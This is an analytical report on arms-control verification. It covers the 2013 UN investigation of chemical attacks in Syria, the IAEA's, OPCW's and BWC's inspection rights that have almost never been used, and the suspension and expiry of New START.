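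### Waiting for Syria's permission

On 19 March 2013, a toxic gas killed 20 people, by the Syrian government's later count, at Khan al-Asal near Aleppo. The government blamed rebels and asked for an investigation the next day. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon established one on 21 March. The United Nations' *Identical letters dated 13 December 2013 from the Secretary-General* (2013) contains the investigators' final report.

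Also on 21 March, France and the United Kingdom asked Ban to investigate Khan al-Asal and two other places, Homs and Otaybah. Syria wanted the team to visit only Khan al-Asal. The UN replied that it had to consider every credible allegation from any member state. Accepting Syria's condition would have let the government choose which attack the UN examined, and it had chosen one in which it claimed to be the victim. The UN's refusal protected the investigation's impartiality but delayed it by months.

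Ban appointed Sellström on 26 March. The team gathered in The Hague on 2 April. An advance party reached Cyprus on 7 April, expecting to continue to Syria soon, but left Cyprus on 12 May. Sellström and the UN's head of disarmament affairs, Angela Kane, went to Damascus in late July to negotiate, and the two sides exchanged letters setting the terms on 13 and 14 August. The team arrived on 18 August with permission to stay for 14 days and investigate three sites: Khan al-Asal, Saraqueb and Sheik Maqsood.

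The team reached Damascus 150 days after Ban's decision. Preparation took the first 17 days, up to the advance party's arrival in Cyprus. Syria and the UN took another 129 days to agree on access, and the team arrived four days later. These figures may understate the preparation time, because the team also used the wait to plan its operations, set rules for interviews and train. But even if it had needed an extra month to prepare, the access talks would still account for about a hundred days. A permanent inspectorate could have saved about two weeks of preparation, but it would also have had to wait in Cyprus for access.

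Working from outside Syria, the team interviewed people in Turkey in June and July about the alleged attack on Saraqueb and observed an autopsy on a woman who had died after it. Several of her organs showed signs of sarin, a nerve agent.

### The attack on Ghouta

Early on 21 August, three days after the team arrived, rockets hit Ghouta, an area of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. Dozens of states asked the UN to investigate, and Ban told the team to make the attack its priority. The Syrian government and the rebels separately agreed to stop fighting for five hours a day from 26 to 29 August.

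The team had 19 members: Sellström, an OPCW group of 13 and a WHO group of five. The Mechanism therefore depended mainly on two permanent organisations, and the OPCW already trained and employed chemical weapons inspectors. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had built and trained its own roster.

On 26 August a sniper fired on the team's convoy, but the team reached the suburb of Moadamiyah and worked there for two hours. It spent another five and a half hours in Zamalka and Ein Tarma on 28 and 29 August. Because time was short, the team had asked local doctors to select survivors in advance. It examined 36 of the 80 survivors the doctors presented and took blood from 34 of those. It interviewed more than 50 survivors and health workers, collected 30 environmental samples and measured the remains of the rockets.

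The team kept a strict chain of custody, a continuous record of who held each sample. Before sampling, its chemists prepared and sealed the wipes on video. Local medical staff drew the blood while UN inspectors watched. At least one inspector stayed with the samples until the team returned to its office, where the inspectors sealed and documented them. On 31 August they handed the samples to OPCW laboratory staff at Rotterdam airport in front of Syrian representatives. The OPCW then divided the samples among independent laboratories.

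One laboratory found signs of sarin in 85 percent of the blood samples and another in 91 percent. On 16 September the United Nations (2013) published the report, which found "clear and convincing evidence" that rockets carrying sarin had struck Ghouta.

The evidence was so good largely because the investigators were already in Damascus and reached the first site within five days of the rocket attack. If the access talks had lasted another two weeks, the team would have been abroad when the attack happened. Most of the evidence from Khan al-Asal was gone. Fighting kept the team away from the site, the Syrian government could not produce the blood it had taken from victims in March, and soil collected six months after the attack there would have proved almost nothing.

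The team returned to Syria in late September to finish its other cases. Member states had reported 16 incidents in total, and the team found enough credible information to pursue seven.

| Alleged attack (2013) | Reported by | Did the team reach the site? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan al-Asal, 19 March | Syria, France, the UK and the US | No | Credible information supports the allegation, without independent proof |
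| Sheik Maqsood, 13 April | The US | No | Not corroborated |
| Saraqueb, 29 April | France and the UK | No | Evidence suggests small-scale use |
| Ghouta, 21 August | Many states | Yes | Clear and convincing evidence of relatively large-scale use |
| Bahhariyeh, 22 August | Syria | No | Not corroborated |
| Jobar, 24 August | Syria | Yes, after mine clearance had disturbed it | Probable small-scale use against soldiers |
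| Ashrafiah Sahnaya, 25 August | Syria | No | Evidence suggests small-scale use against soldiers |

The team did not rely on evidence from either side's supporters because it could not verify who had handled the samples. Russia had supplied a report of sarin at Khan al-Asal, and France had supplied one of sarin at Saraqueb. The team did use blood that the Syrian government had taken from soldiers in Jobar and Ashrafiah Sahnaya, because DNA tests confirmed whose it was.

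### Who fired the rockets

The investigators did not name the attacker in any of these cases. IPS's *U.N. Team Confirms Syria Chemical Attack but Not Culpability* (2013) reported that their terms of reference limited them to establishing the facts of use and gave them no authority to determine guilt. The government and the rebels continued to blame each other. But the UN report included details that others could use to work out who was responsible, such as the rockets' dimensions and the direction some of them came from.

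This limit probably made it easier for Syria to admit the team, since a government is less likely to let in investigators who may accuse it. It also meant that the team's strongest finding left open the main political question of who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which UNODA calls a "unique undertaking" for either organisation. According to Sellström's *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*, the Mechanism held the Syrian government responsible for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and it blamed the Islamic State group for attacks with sulfur mustard.

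The new body depended on the Council for its mandate, and Russia blocked the mandate's renewal in November 2017. The body had also started without permanent staff or a leader. Sellström, who advised it, estimates that it did only about six months of effective work in each one-year term. He also says that some of its investigators were so sure who was guilty that they refused to consider other explanations, a danger that the 2013 team partly avoided by not trying to determine who was responsible.

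### Syria applies a treaty before it is bound

Syria deposited its instrument of accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, the day the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate its chemical weapons. The threat of American air strikes is a better explanation for this decision than the UN investigation. Sellström writes that Syria joined after the investigation and in response to international pressure, but the report on Ghouta came out two days after the accession, so its published findings cannot have caused the decision. As in Iraq, inspectors made it possible to check promises the government had made under military pressure.

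The Convention enters into force for a new member 30 days after that member deposits its accession, which meant 14 October for Syria. Syria declared that it would apply the Convention provisionally until then. The Convention has no clause on provisional application, so the arrangement depended on Syria's declaration and on the other members' willingness to accept it. The OPCW could therefore treat Syria as bound at once. Its Executive Council set a timetable for destroying the weapons on 27 September, and inspectors began work in Syria on 1 October, before the Convention was in force there.

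A state can normally end provisional application easily, as Iran showed in 2021. The Security Council removed most of the risk that Syria would do so within two weeks, when it adopted Resolution 2118, also on 27 September. The resolution ordered Syria to comply with the OPCW's timetable, and Syria could not cancel that duty by sending a notice.

The inspectors found about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons by the end of October. The OPCW-UN Joint Mission oversaw the elimination of the programme from 16 October 2013 to 30 September 2014, and the last of the declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014. This was a large and fast disarmament operation during a civil war, but it covered only what Syria had declared. If the finding on Khan Shaykhun is right, the government hid some sarin or the means to make it, or produced more later. Chlorine was even harder to control because it has many civilian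 uses.

### Preparing for a biological attack

Kane told member states in March 2015 that the investigation had shown that the Mechanism was effective and impartial, but that the UN should prepare better for the next investigation. UNODA's *High Representative briefs member States on the lessons-learned exercise* (2015) records that her recommendations covered activation, the unity of the mission, partnerships and training. Kane also asked governments to help pay for regular courses.

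Since then UNODA has concentrated on biological attacks. Nearly every country now belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW would lead most chemical investigations. In September 2026 the UN was ready to investigate alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war (Harisi, 2026, *UN ready to investigate use of chemical weapons in Sudan civil war*), but Sudan is a party to the Convention, so the OPCW would normally be responsible. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a procedure for complaining to the Security Council. A team investigating a biological attack could not borrow 13 trained inspectors, as Sellström did, and would have to rely far more on the roster.

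The July 2026 issue of UNODA's newsletter, *The Secretary-General’s Mechanism*, reports a roster of 649 qualified experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories. Far fewer people have had recent training. In 2022 UNODA began a tiered programme in which experts take a basic course and then learn particular skills, such as decontamination or interviewing witnesses. The three courses it reported for 2026 up to July had 42 places in total. The seventh basic course since 2022, held in Johannesburg, had 16 participants. If the others were about the same size, the programme has given basic training to roughly a sixth of the experts, though some of the rest trained earlier.

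UNODA also contacts the experts and laboratories once a year to test whether they would answer a call, most recently in September 2025, according to its January 2026 issue. It gives governments the results for their own nominees on request. In October 2025 it held its first refresher course, partly for experts whose basic training was more than five years old. It scheduled a pilot simulation exercise in Brindisi, Italy, for 30 November to 4 December 2026.

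The laboratories need separate preparation because their results would have to convince even governments that disliked the findings. Germany's Robert Koch Institute sends laboratories test samples to see whether they identify the contents correctly. It planned a round on toxins for June 2026 and one on bacteria and viruses for November. Even a correct identification might not settle a case, because the same germ may occur naturally and investigators would also have to show that the outbreak was deliberate. All three investigations under the current guidelines concerned chemical weapons, so nobody knows how well the Mechanism would handle a biological case.

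Voluntary donations pay for most of the preparation. Canada and the United Kingdom finance many of the courses, and Germany, Portugal, South Africa and Spain also contribute money or services. In January 2026 UNODA warned that donors' budget problems had made funding "less predictable" and might force it to do less. The United Kingdom gave another $847,500 in March, and courses continued. The nuclear test ban's preparatory commission can bill its members each year, whereas UNODA has to keep asking for donations. Without them, its experts' skills would lapse even though it would still have the authority to investigate.

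### Whether the Mechanism is independent

In October 2026 Russia and 17 other states asked Secretary-General António Guterres to review the Mechanism, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Sputnik's Chinese edition lists Algeria, China, Iran and Kazakhstan among the signatories. Kazakov (2026) reports in *Россия и еще 17 стран призвали ООН пересмотреть механизм расследования химатак* that they object that the Mechanism's principles and procedures have not changed since the General Assembly approved them in 1990. This is true of the main guidelines, but the technical appendices were revised in 2007. Rules that predate both the OPCW and modern genetic analysis may well need updating. However, governments could use a review to weaken the trigger, for example by requiring a Security Council vote before each investigation.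 Nothing in the reported appeal asks for this, but Russia's vetoes on Iran, North Korea and Syria give supporters of the Mechanism reason to worry.

A more serious objection is that inspections are a tool of Western control. Sellström defends inspections but acknowledges that many people outside the West see them this way, partly because so many qualified staff and so much of the intelligence come from Western countries. The OPCW-designated laboratories that helped his team were in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. Most of today's donors are also Western, and UNODA says that Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America are underrepresented on the roster.

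UNODA replies that any state may nominate experts and laboratories, and it pays for some laboratories from underrepresented regions to attend workshops. Its review of the Syrian case, summarised in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (2015), found the Mechanism "effective, impartial and objective", but UNODA runs the Mechanism. The 2013 investigation is better evidence of impartiality. The team applied the same standard to French and Russian samples, and it found probable or possible attacks on government soldiers that Syria had reported and Western governments had not.

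That record is stronger evidence against the charge of bias in 2013 than against the concern about money. Donors can influence which skills the experts learn and how many train, even if they have no part in any investigation. Funding the courses from the UN's regular budget would reduce this influence, and Russia, China and the other critics could propose it without changing the guidelines.

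## Inspection rights in force but almost never used

Syria could keep the UN's investigators waiting in 2013 because it had never agreed to admit them. Many states have agreed to inspections or investigations in advance. Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted that the IAEA may ask to see places the country has not declared. The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must open any site that another member names. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised to cooperate with any investigation that the Security Council starts. These provisions are all in force, but governments and inspectors have hardly ever used them.

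| Power | Who can start it | Who can stop it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | The IAEA | The inspected state, by refusing, although this may breach its agreement | Romania in 1992, at its own request; North Korea in 1993, which refused |
| Challenge inspection (Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX) | Any member state | At least 31 of the 41 members of the OPCW's Executive Council, within 12 hours | None |
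| Complaint to the Security Council (Biological Weapons Convention, Article VI) | Any member state can complain, but only the Council can open an investigation | Any permanent member, or seven members who do not vote in favour | Russia in 2022; the Council rejected an investigation |

### The IAEA's demand to North Korea

The standard safeguards agreement allows special inspections, which can extend beyond the declared sites that inspectors visit routinely. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) reproduces the relevant articles of North Korea's agreement. Under Article 73, the agency may make a special inspection if its information is "not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". Article 77 requires the agency and the state to consult first, and the agency obtains the extra access "in agreement with" the state. If they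 cannot agree, they can use the agreement's dispute procedure. In urgent cases, the IAEA's Board of Governors can call on the state under Article 18 to act without delay. A British minister told Parliament in December 1992 that special inspections have no fixed notice period (Hansard, 1992).

The IAEA paid little attention to undeclared sites until 1991, when inspectors in Iraq uncovered a nuclear weapons programme that routine inspections had missed. A speaker at the agency's 1992 General Conference said that the Board had since confirmed its authority to make special inspections wherever there were signs of undeclared nuclear material or activities. Brazil disputed this in a statement to the Board, quoted in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), saying that the decision of February 1992 concerned the first declarations of two countries and set no general principle.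 Brazil may be right about that meeting, but the agency's authority did not depend on it, because Article 73 already covered locations outside the routine inspections.

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. The next month, the country declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990 from the damaged fuel of a small reactor. Separation leaves radioactive waste, and the isotopes in the plutonium and the waste should be consistent if both came from the same fuel. The inspectors' samples were inconsistent, so there had to be more of both. Blix, then head of the IAEA, compared the samples to "two gloves which don't match" in a Security Council briefing published by the IAEA (1993). The samples suggested several separation operations but could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

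The waste was easier to look for than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but Blix said that separating each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite pictures from a third party pointed to two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre. IAEA officials had visited one of them in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building that held military equipment. The pictures, taken during construction, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. At the other site, North Korea was burying what looked like a waste store under earth and planting trees on top.

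Blix first asked for an informal visit, relying on an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site. This seemed "less dramatic" than a special inspection, which the IAEA had never before demanded at an undeclared site. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and objected to the agency's use of another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites.

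The Board examined the satellite pictures in a closed session and on 25 February declared access "essential and urgent". On 10 March North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise as a reason not to consider receiving inspectors. Two days later it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Withdrawal takes three months, so the safeguards agreement still applied, but North Korea continued to refuse access. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in breach of the agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

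The Council adopted Resolution 825 on 11 May. According to the IAEA's *Letter dated 16 September 1993 from the Director General* (1993), the resolution called on North Korea to comply and asked Blix to continue consultations. It imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its main nuclear facilities. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but almost ten years after the request the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

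The request forced a decision, though it did not get the inspectors into either site. North Korea had spent months discussing the discrepancies without resolving them. 51 days after Blix invoked Article 73, the Board had a clear refusal on which to base a finding.

### Why the IAEA did not demand access in Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria that the United States later identified as an almost finished nuclear reactor. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the ruins and built over them. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused further visits to the site, but the agency never requested a special inspection.

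The destruction of the building probably explains much of this. An inspection could no longer stop the reactor from operating, and the best physical evidence was gone. Syria would also probably have refused, as North Korea had, and the agency could not count on a united Board. In June 2011 the Board was able to find, without a special inspection, that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. It reported Syria to the Security Council by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions. The Council took no action, so a formal refusal would probably have added little.

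That reasoning is weaker for the other sites the agency suspected were linked to the reactor. Israel had not bombed them, and a prompt special inspection might have found equipment or uranium there.

### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most powerful of these rules. Under Article IX, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory or under its control. The requesting state must explain its suspicion, but the inspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's director-general must notify that state at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

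The Executive Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if three quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention. The two states involved cannot vote. The inspection goes ahead if 11 of the Council's 41 members do not vote to stop it. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, a state that wants an inspection would need to win 30 votes.

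The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons through "managed access", which the Convention's Verification Annex sets out in detail. It can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, switch off computers and ask the inspectors to choose rooms at random. It can also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the Convention. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way. It must let the inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A determined government could use those days to destroy papers or clean a laboratory, though it would find it harder to empty a large weapons store.

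No member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). None is known to have been requested in 2026 either. By July 2025, no member had used the Convention's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. Governments have instead asked the OPCW for other kinds of missions, in countries including Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

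The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections. In December 2024 it held a workshop for 16 people on how to carry one out, and in May 2025 it took 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise complex scenarios with live chemical agents. But training has been uneven. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2024) records courses but no exercises in the year to May 2024. Most inspectors can serve for no more than seven years, which makes it hard to retain experience, so members have let the OPCW rehire some former inspectors.

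Many member states have neglected their part of the preparations. By the end of May 2025, 51 had not named the airports or other points of entry that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for the team. Ninety-nine had made no standing arrangement for clearing an inspection aircraft to land, down from 138 a year earlier. The 12-hour notice period is of little use if the team cannot get permission to land. The OPCW warned that such gaps in preparation could seriously delay an inspection.

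Money has since become a bigger problem. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that in November 2026 the OPCW lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States had not paid its dues. Andrea Stricker and Gregory Koblentz warn in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump should fund OPCW amid Iran chemical weapons threat* that the organisation may have to suspend training and cancel inspections. They also note that the United States accuses Iran of running a chemical weapons programme. Washington could ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection to test that accusation, but it has not done so.

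### Russia's complaint about biological laboratories

Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council and should include all possible evidence. Parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Council does not have to start one, and a permanent member can veto it. During the negotiations, governments discussed asking the permanent members to give up this veto, but the final text contains no such promise.

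No state filed a complaint under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention for 47 years, despite good reasons to do so. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the Convention. In 1980 the United States asked Moscow about an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, but it did not file a complaint, and a Soviet veto would have blocked any investigation. Russia's president later blamed the outbreak on the military.

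Russia filed the first complaint on 24 October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief had told the Council in March that the UN knew of no such programme. In September, 89 states had discussed the charges at a consultative meeting under Article V. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts that the meeting ended without consensus on whether the charges had merit.

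Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report within about four weeks. On 2 November, China and Russia voted for it; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and the ten elected members abstained, according to the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022). The draft was seven votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto.

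Russia complained that Western governments had substituted their own judgement for an investigation. A state may indeed need an investigation to obtain the evidence that others demand before authorising one. But the elected members did not ask for proof. Norway reviewed the Russian documents and found that they pointed to legitimate public health work. Mexico said that the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss a complaint, but that Russia had not supplied credible evidence. It also thought the deadline unrealistic and objected to a party to the war sitting on the commission. A better supported complaint with an independent team might have won more votes, though any permanent member could still have vetoed it.

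The UN Charter may offer a way around the veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on measures to settle it peacefully, and an investigation of this kind arguably counts as such a measure. The Council has rarely applied this rule. Russia's draft would have failed even under this rule, since Russia would also have had to abstain, leaving only China in favour.

### Why states leave the rights alone

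A state that demands an inspection takes a risk, because if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim they cleared it, even if it moved the evidence before they arrived. Article IX increases the risk. The Executive Council must consider afterwards whether the request was an abuse, and may charge the requesting state for the costs. This helps explain why the United States accuses Iran without asking for an inspection. The explanation also fits the case of Syria's reactor, where little remained to find. North Korea is an expected exception, because the IAEA already had laboratory results and satellite pictures. Russia's case fits less well, because its evidence was weak. But Russia had proposed a commission that would include itself, and it could gain publicity from the complaint whatever the outcome.

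Fear of retaliation better explains the IAEA's caution. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT 31 days after the request. It had other motives, including hostility to the American exercise, but its statement also attacked the agency's impartiality. Since then, anyone weighing a special inspection has had to consider whether it might drive the state out of the treaty and end ordinary inspections as well. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state could respond by requesting a challenge inspection of its own. No state has done this, and the possibility should worry a compliant state less than a guilty one. Russia had little reason to fear retaliation in 2022, since it was already at war with Ukraine and under heavy Western sanctions.

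The risk of losing secrets may deter a state from requesting an inspection. The state may fear that a counter-challenge would bring inspectors into its own military laboratories or chemical plants. Managed access reduces this risk but does not remove it. The state may also have to reveal how it learned of a suspicious site. In the North Korean case, the IAEA's Board saw the satellite pictures behind closed doors, which shows that governments can overcome this problem. Information from a spy or an intercepted call would be harder to share. Russia's complaint failed for lack of support, not because of secrecy.

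States have handled many chemical weapons cases informally. Germany and the United Kingdom, for example, could invite OPCW experts to confirm poisonings that had affected them. Russia, which accuses Ukraine of using toxic chemicals, expects a visit by OPCW experts in 2027, the Russian newspaper Izvestia reported in November 2026. But an invitation from the accusing state does not give the experts access to sites in the state it accuses.

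Syria shows both the value and the limits of consent. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, considered a challenge inspection after a chemical attack killed about 43 people in Douma in April 2018, and called it "uncharted territory". No state requested one. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities helped the OPCW look for weapons that Assad had hidden. OPCW (2026) describes a January visit by inspectors to a military base with undeclared items, after Syria provided the information they needed to travel safely. In May the inspectors reported dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Cooperation has worked better than a challenge probably would have, but it took a change of government,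 and members had not used their right to demand access in the more than ten years before that.

Disuse probably makes these inspection rights harder to invoke. Blix avoided the words "special inspection" at first because the step was so unusual. After almost thirty years without one, a first challenge inspection would attract far more attention than a routine procedure. Governments would read it as a serious accusation even if the requesting state only wanted to settle a doubt.

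### Whether an unused right deters

A right of inspection could prevent violations without anyone invoking it. A government might decide not to build a weapons plant because another state could demand to see it. The right could also lead a suspected state to quietly invite a visit rather than face a formal demand. Neither effect would produce a formal request, so the number of requests does not measure whether the right works.

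The known violations are evidence that these inspection rights are not a strong deterrent. North Korea tried to hide its waste, which suggests that it feared discovery, but it had apparently separated the plutonium anyway. Assad's government kept chemical munitions even though any other member could have demanded to inspect their hiding places. The Soviet Union had even less to fear from Article VI, because it could veto an investigation. But these cases are little help in estimating how often deterrence succeeds, because a weapons programme that a government never started may leave only a few papers in an archive.

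Internal government papers would be the best evidence of whether unused inspection rights influence states. They might show officials rejecting a site because inspectors could reach it, or splitting up a stockpile to make it harder to find. Syria's new authorities could help by letting researchers examine the old government's files and interview the people who decided what to declare. If those officials never discussed a challenge inspection, the right probably had little influence on them. Researchers could also check whether states have offered voluntary access soon after another government privately threatened a formal request. Comparing countries inside and outside a treaty would be less useful, because governments that plan to cheat may be less likely to join.

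Until such evidence appears, it is reasonable to assume that an unused inspection right deters violations only a little, and mainly at large, fixed installations that a government could not clear in a few days. Deterrence also depends on whether a government believes that another state will request an inspection and that inspectors will come. OPCW members could make this more believable by paying their dues, arranging landing permission and agreeing to host larger exercises. They could not stage a real challenge inspection for practice, because Article IX requires states to refrain from unfounded requests. But two friendly governments with a genuine, minor doubt about a chemical plant could settle it through a challenge inspection, which would make the next request seem less hostile.

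## Arms treaties suspended and never resumed

Inspections under New START were routine, unlike the rights that nobody invokes. For nine years, American or Russian inspectors visited the other country's nuclear sites about three times a month. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, and it expired in 2026 with the suspension still in place. Russia had also suspended a treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, and it left that treaty in 2023. In 2025 Ukraine declared that it was suspending the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

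### How New START worked

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Both countries had met these limits by February 2018, according to Parsie (2024), in *Has New START Reached a Dead End?*

Each country watched the other's forces by satellite, and the treaty banned interference with this monitoring. Twice a year they exchanged databases that included the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between exchanges they notified each other when a missile moved or entered storage. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, so the other side could track it.

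Each side could make 18 inspections a year. Johnson's *Sealing Pandora's Box* explains that up to ten could be at bases for deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed or converted ones. At a missile base, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts declared how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. Inspectors checked only a small sample, but a host that lied could not know which missile they would pick.

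By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections, sent 25,449 notifications and made 42 data exchanges, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). They had also held 19 meetings of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which dealt with disputes and practical questions. All the inspections took place before the pandemic, so both sides had used nearly all of their allowance.

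### From a pause to a suspension

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020. In February 2021, with inspections still on hold, they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it intended to conduct an inspection. Within a day, Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt from inspection.

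New START allowed temporary exemptions from inspection, but the United States argued that they were for specific problems at specific sites. Russia said that Western sanctions prevented its inspectors from travelling, which gave the Americans an unfair advantage. The U.S. State Department's *Russian Noncompliance with and Invalid Suspension of the New START Treaty* (2023) says that the inspectors had visas and that their aircraft had usable routes. Russia could have tested this by requesting an inspection, but it had not announced one since 25 February 2020. Russia later added that Ukraine had attacked some of the bases with American help. That might have justified closing those bases to inspectors for a time, but not every base in Russia.

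The commission was due to meet in Egypt in November 2022 to discuss inspections. *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia called the meeting off four days beforehand, on orders from the highest "political level". In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach. President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February, stressing that Russia was not withdrawing. The suspension took effect on 28 February.

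The United States responded with countermeasures rather than suspending the treaty in return. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that international law allows in response to another state's breach. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four, all covering things Russia had already stopped doing.

| Element | Russia | United States |
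|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas from June 2023 |
| Data exchange twice a year | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in March 2023, but published its totals that May |
| Notifications of movements and status | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Flight data from missile tests | Refused to meet to agree on an exchange | Stopped in June 2023 |
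| Notice of missile launches under a 1988 agreement | Promised to continue | Continued |
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Promised to keep them | Kept them |

In September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep the treaty's limits for at least a year after it expired. The offer did not cover inspections or data exchanges. President Trump said it sounded "like a good idea", but the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) says that no formal answer came. Trump wanted a broader agreement that included China. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires* that the United States could have accepted the offer and pursued China at the same time. This seems right, since the offer would have required little of Washington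 and lasted only a year.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it. The Russian Foreign Ministry declared that Russia and the United States were free of all obligations under it. Six days later Russian officials said they would keep to the treaty's limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). When asked later that month, US assistant secretary of state Christopher Yeaw said he knew of no "gentlemen's agreement" to keep to the limits, Antiwar.com reported in *State Department Official*. In June NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing them.

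The two countries' militaries restored a high-level dialogue when the treaty expired, but negotiations on new limits have not begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said in September that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the five main nuclear powers have had such a dialogue since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. On 20 November the Russian broadcaster RT quoted a deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, as saying he saw no grounds yet for early disarmament talks.

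### Whether Russia could suspend the treaty

New START allowed a party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, under a clause quoted in IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension*. The treaty did not mention suspension. Rose Gottemoeller and Marshall Brown, who helped negotiate it for the United States, concluded that it did not permit Russia's suspension.

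Despite the treaty's silence, a state can still rely on Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, on material breach, as a 2023 article for the Hoover Institution points out. Article 62, on changed circumstances, may also apply. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law. In a February 2023 statement, the Russian Foreign Ministry made both arguments without citing either provision.

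The alleged breach concerned 56 missile launchers on American submarines and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had converted them so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons, and it stopped counting them toward the treaty limit. Russia said it could not confirm the conversions. In March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum allowed. If the 97 disputed ones still counted, the total was 897, and an excess of that size would probably be a material breach.

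The United States replied that it had demonstrated the conversions as the treaty required and that Russia could inspect the results. The two sides had also agreed on extra voluntary measures for the submarine launchers. Russia had raised the same complaint for years before it agreed in 2021 to extend the treaty for another five years. Under Article 45, Russia may have lost the right to invoke the alleged breach by agreeing to the extension. It could answer that it never stopped protesting, but it had extended the treaty despite the dispute, and little about the launchers had changed by 2023.

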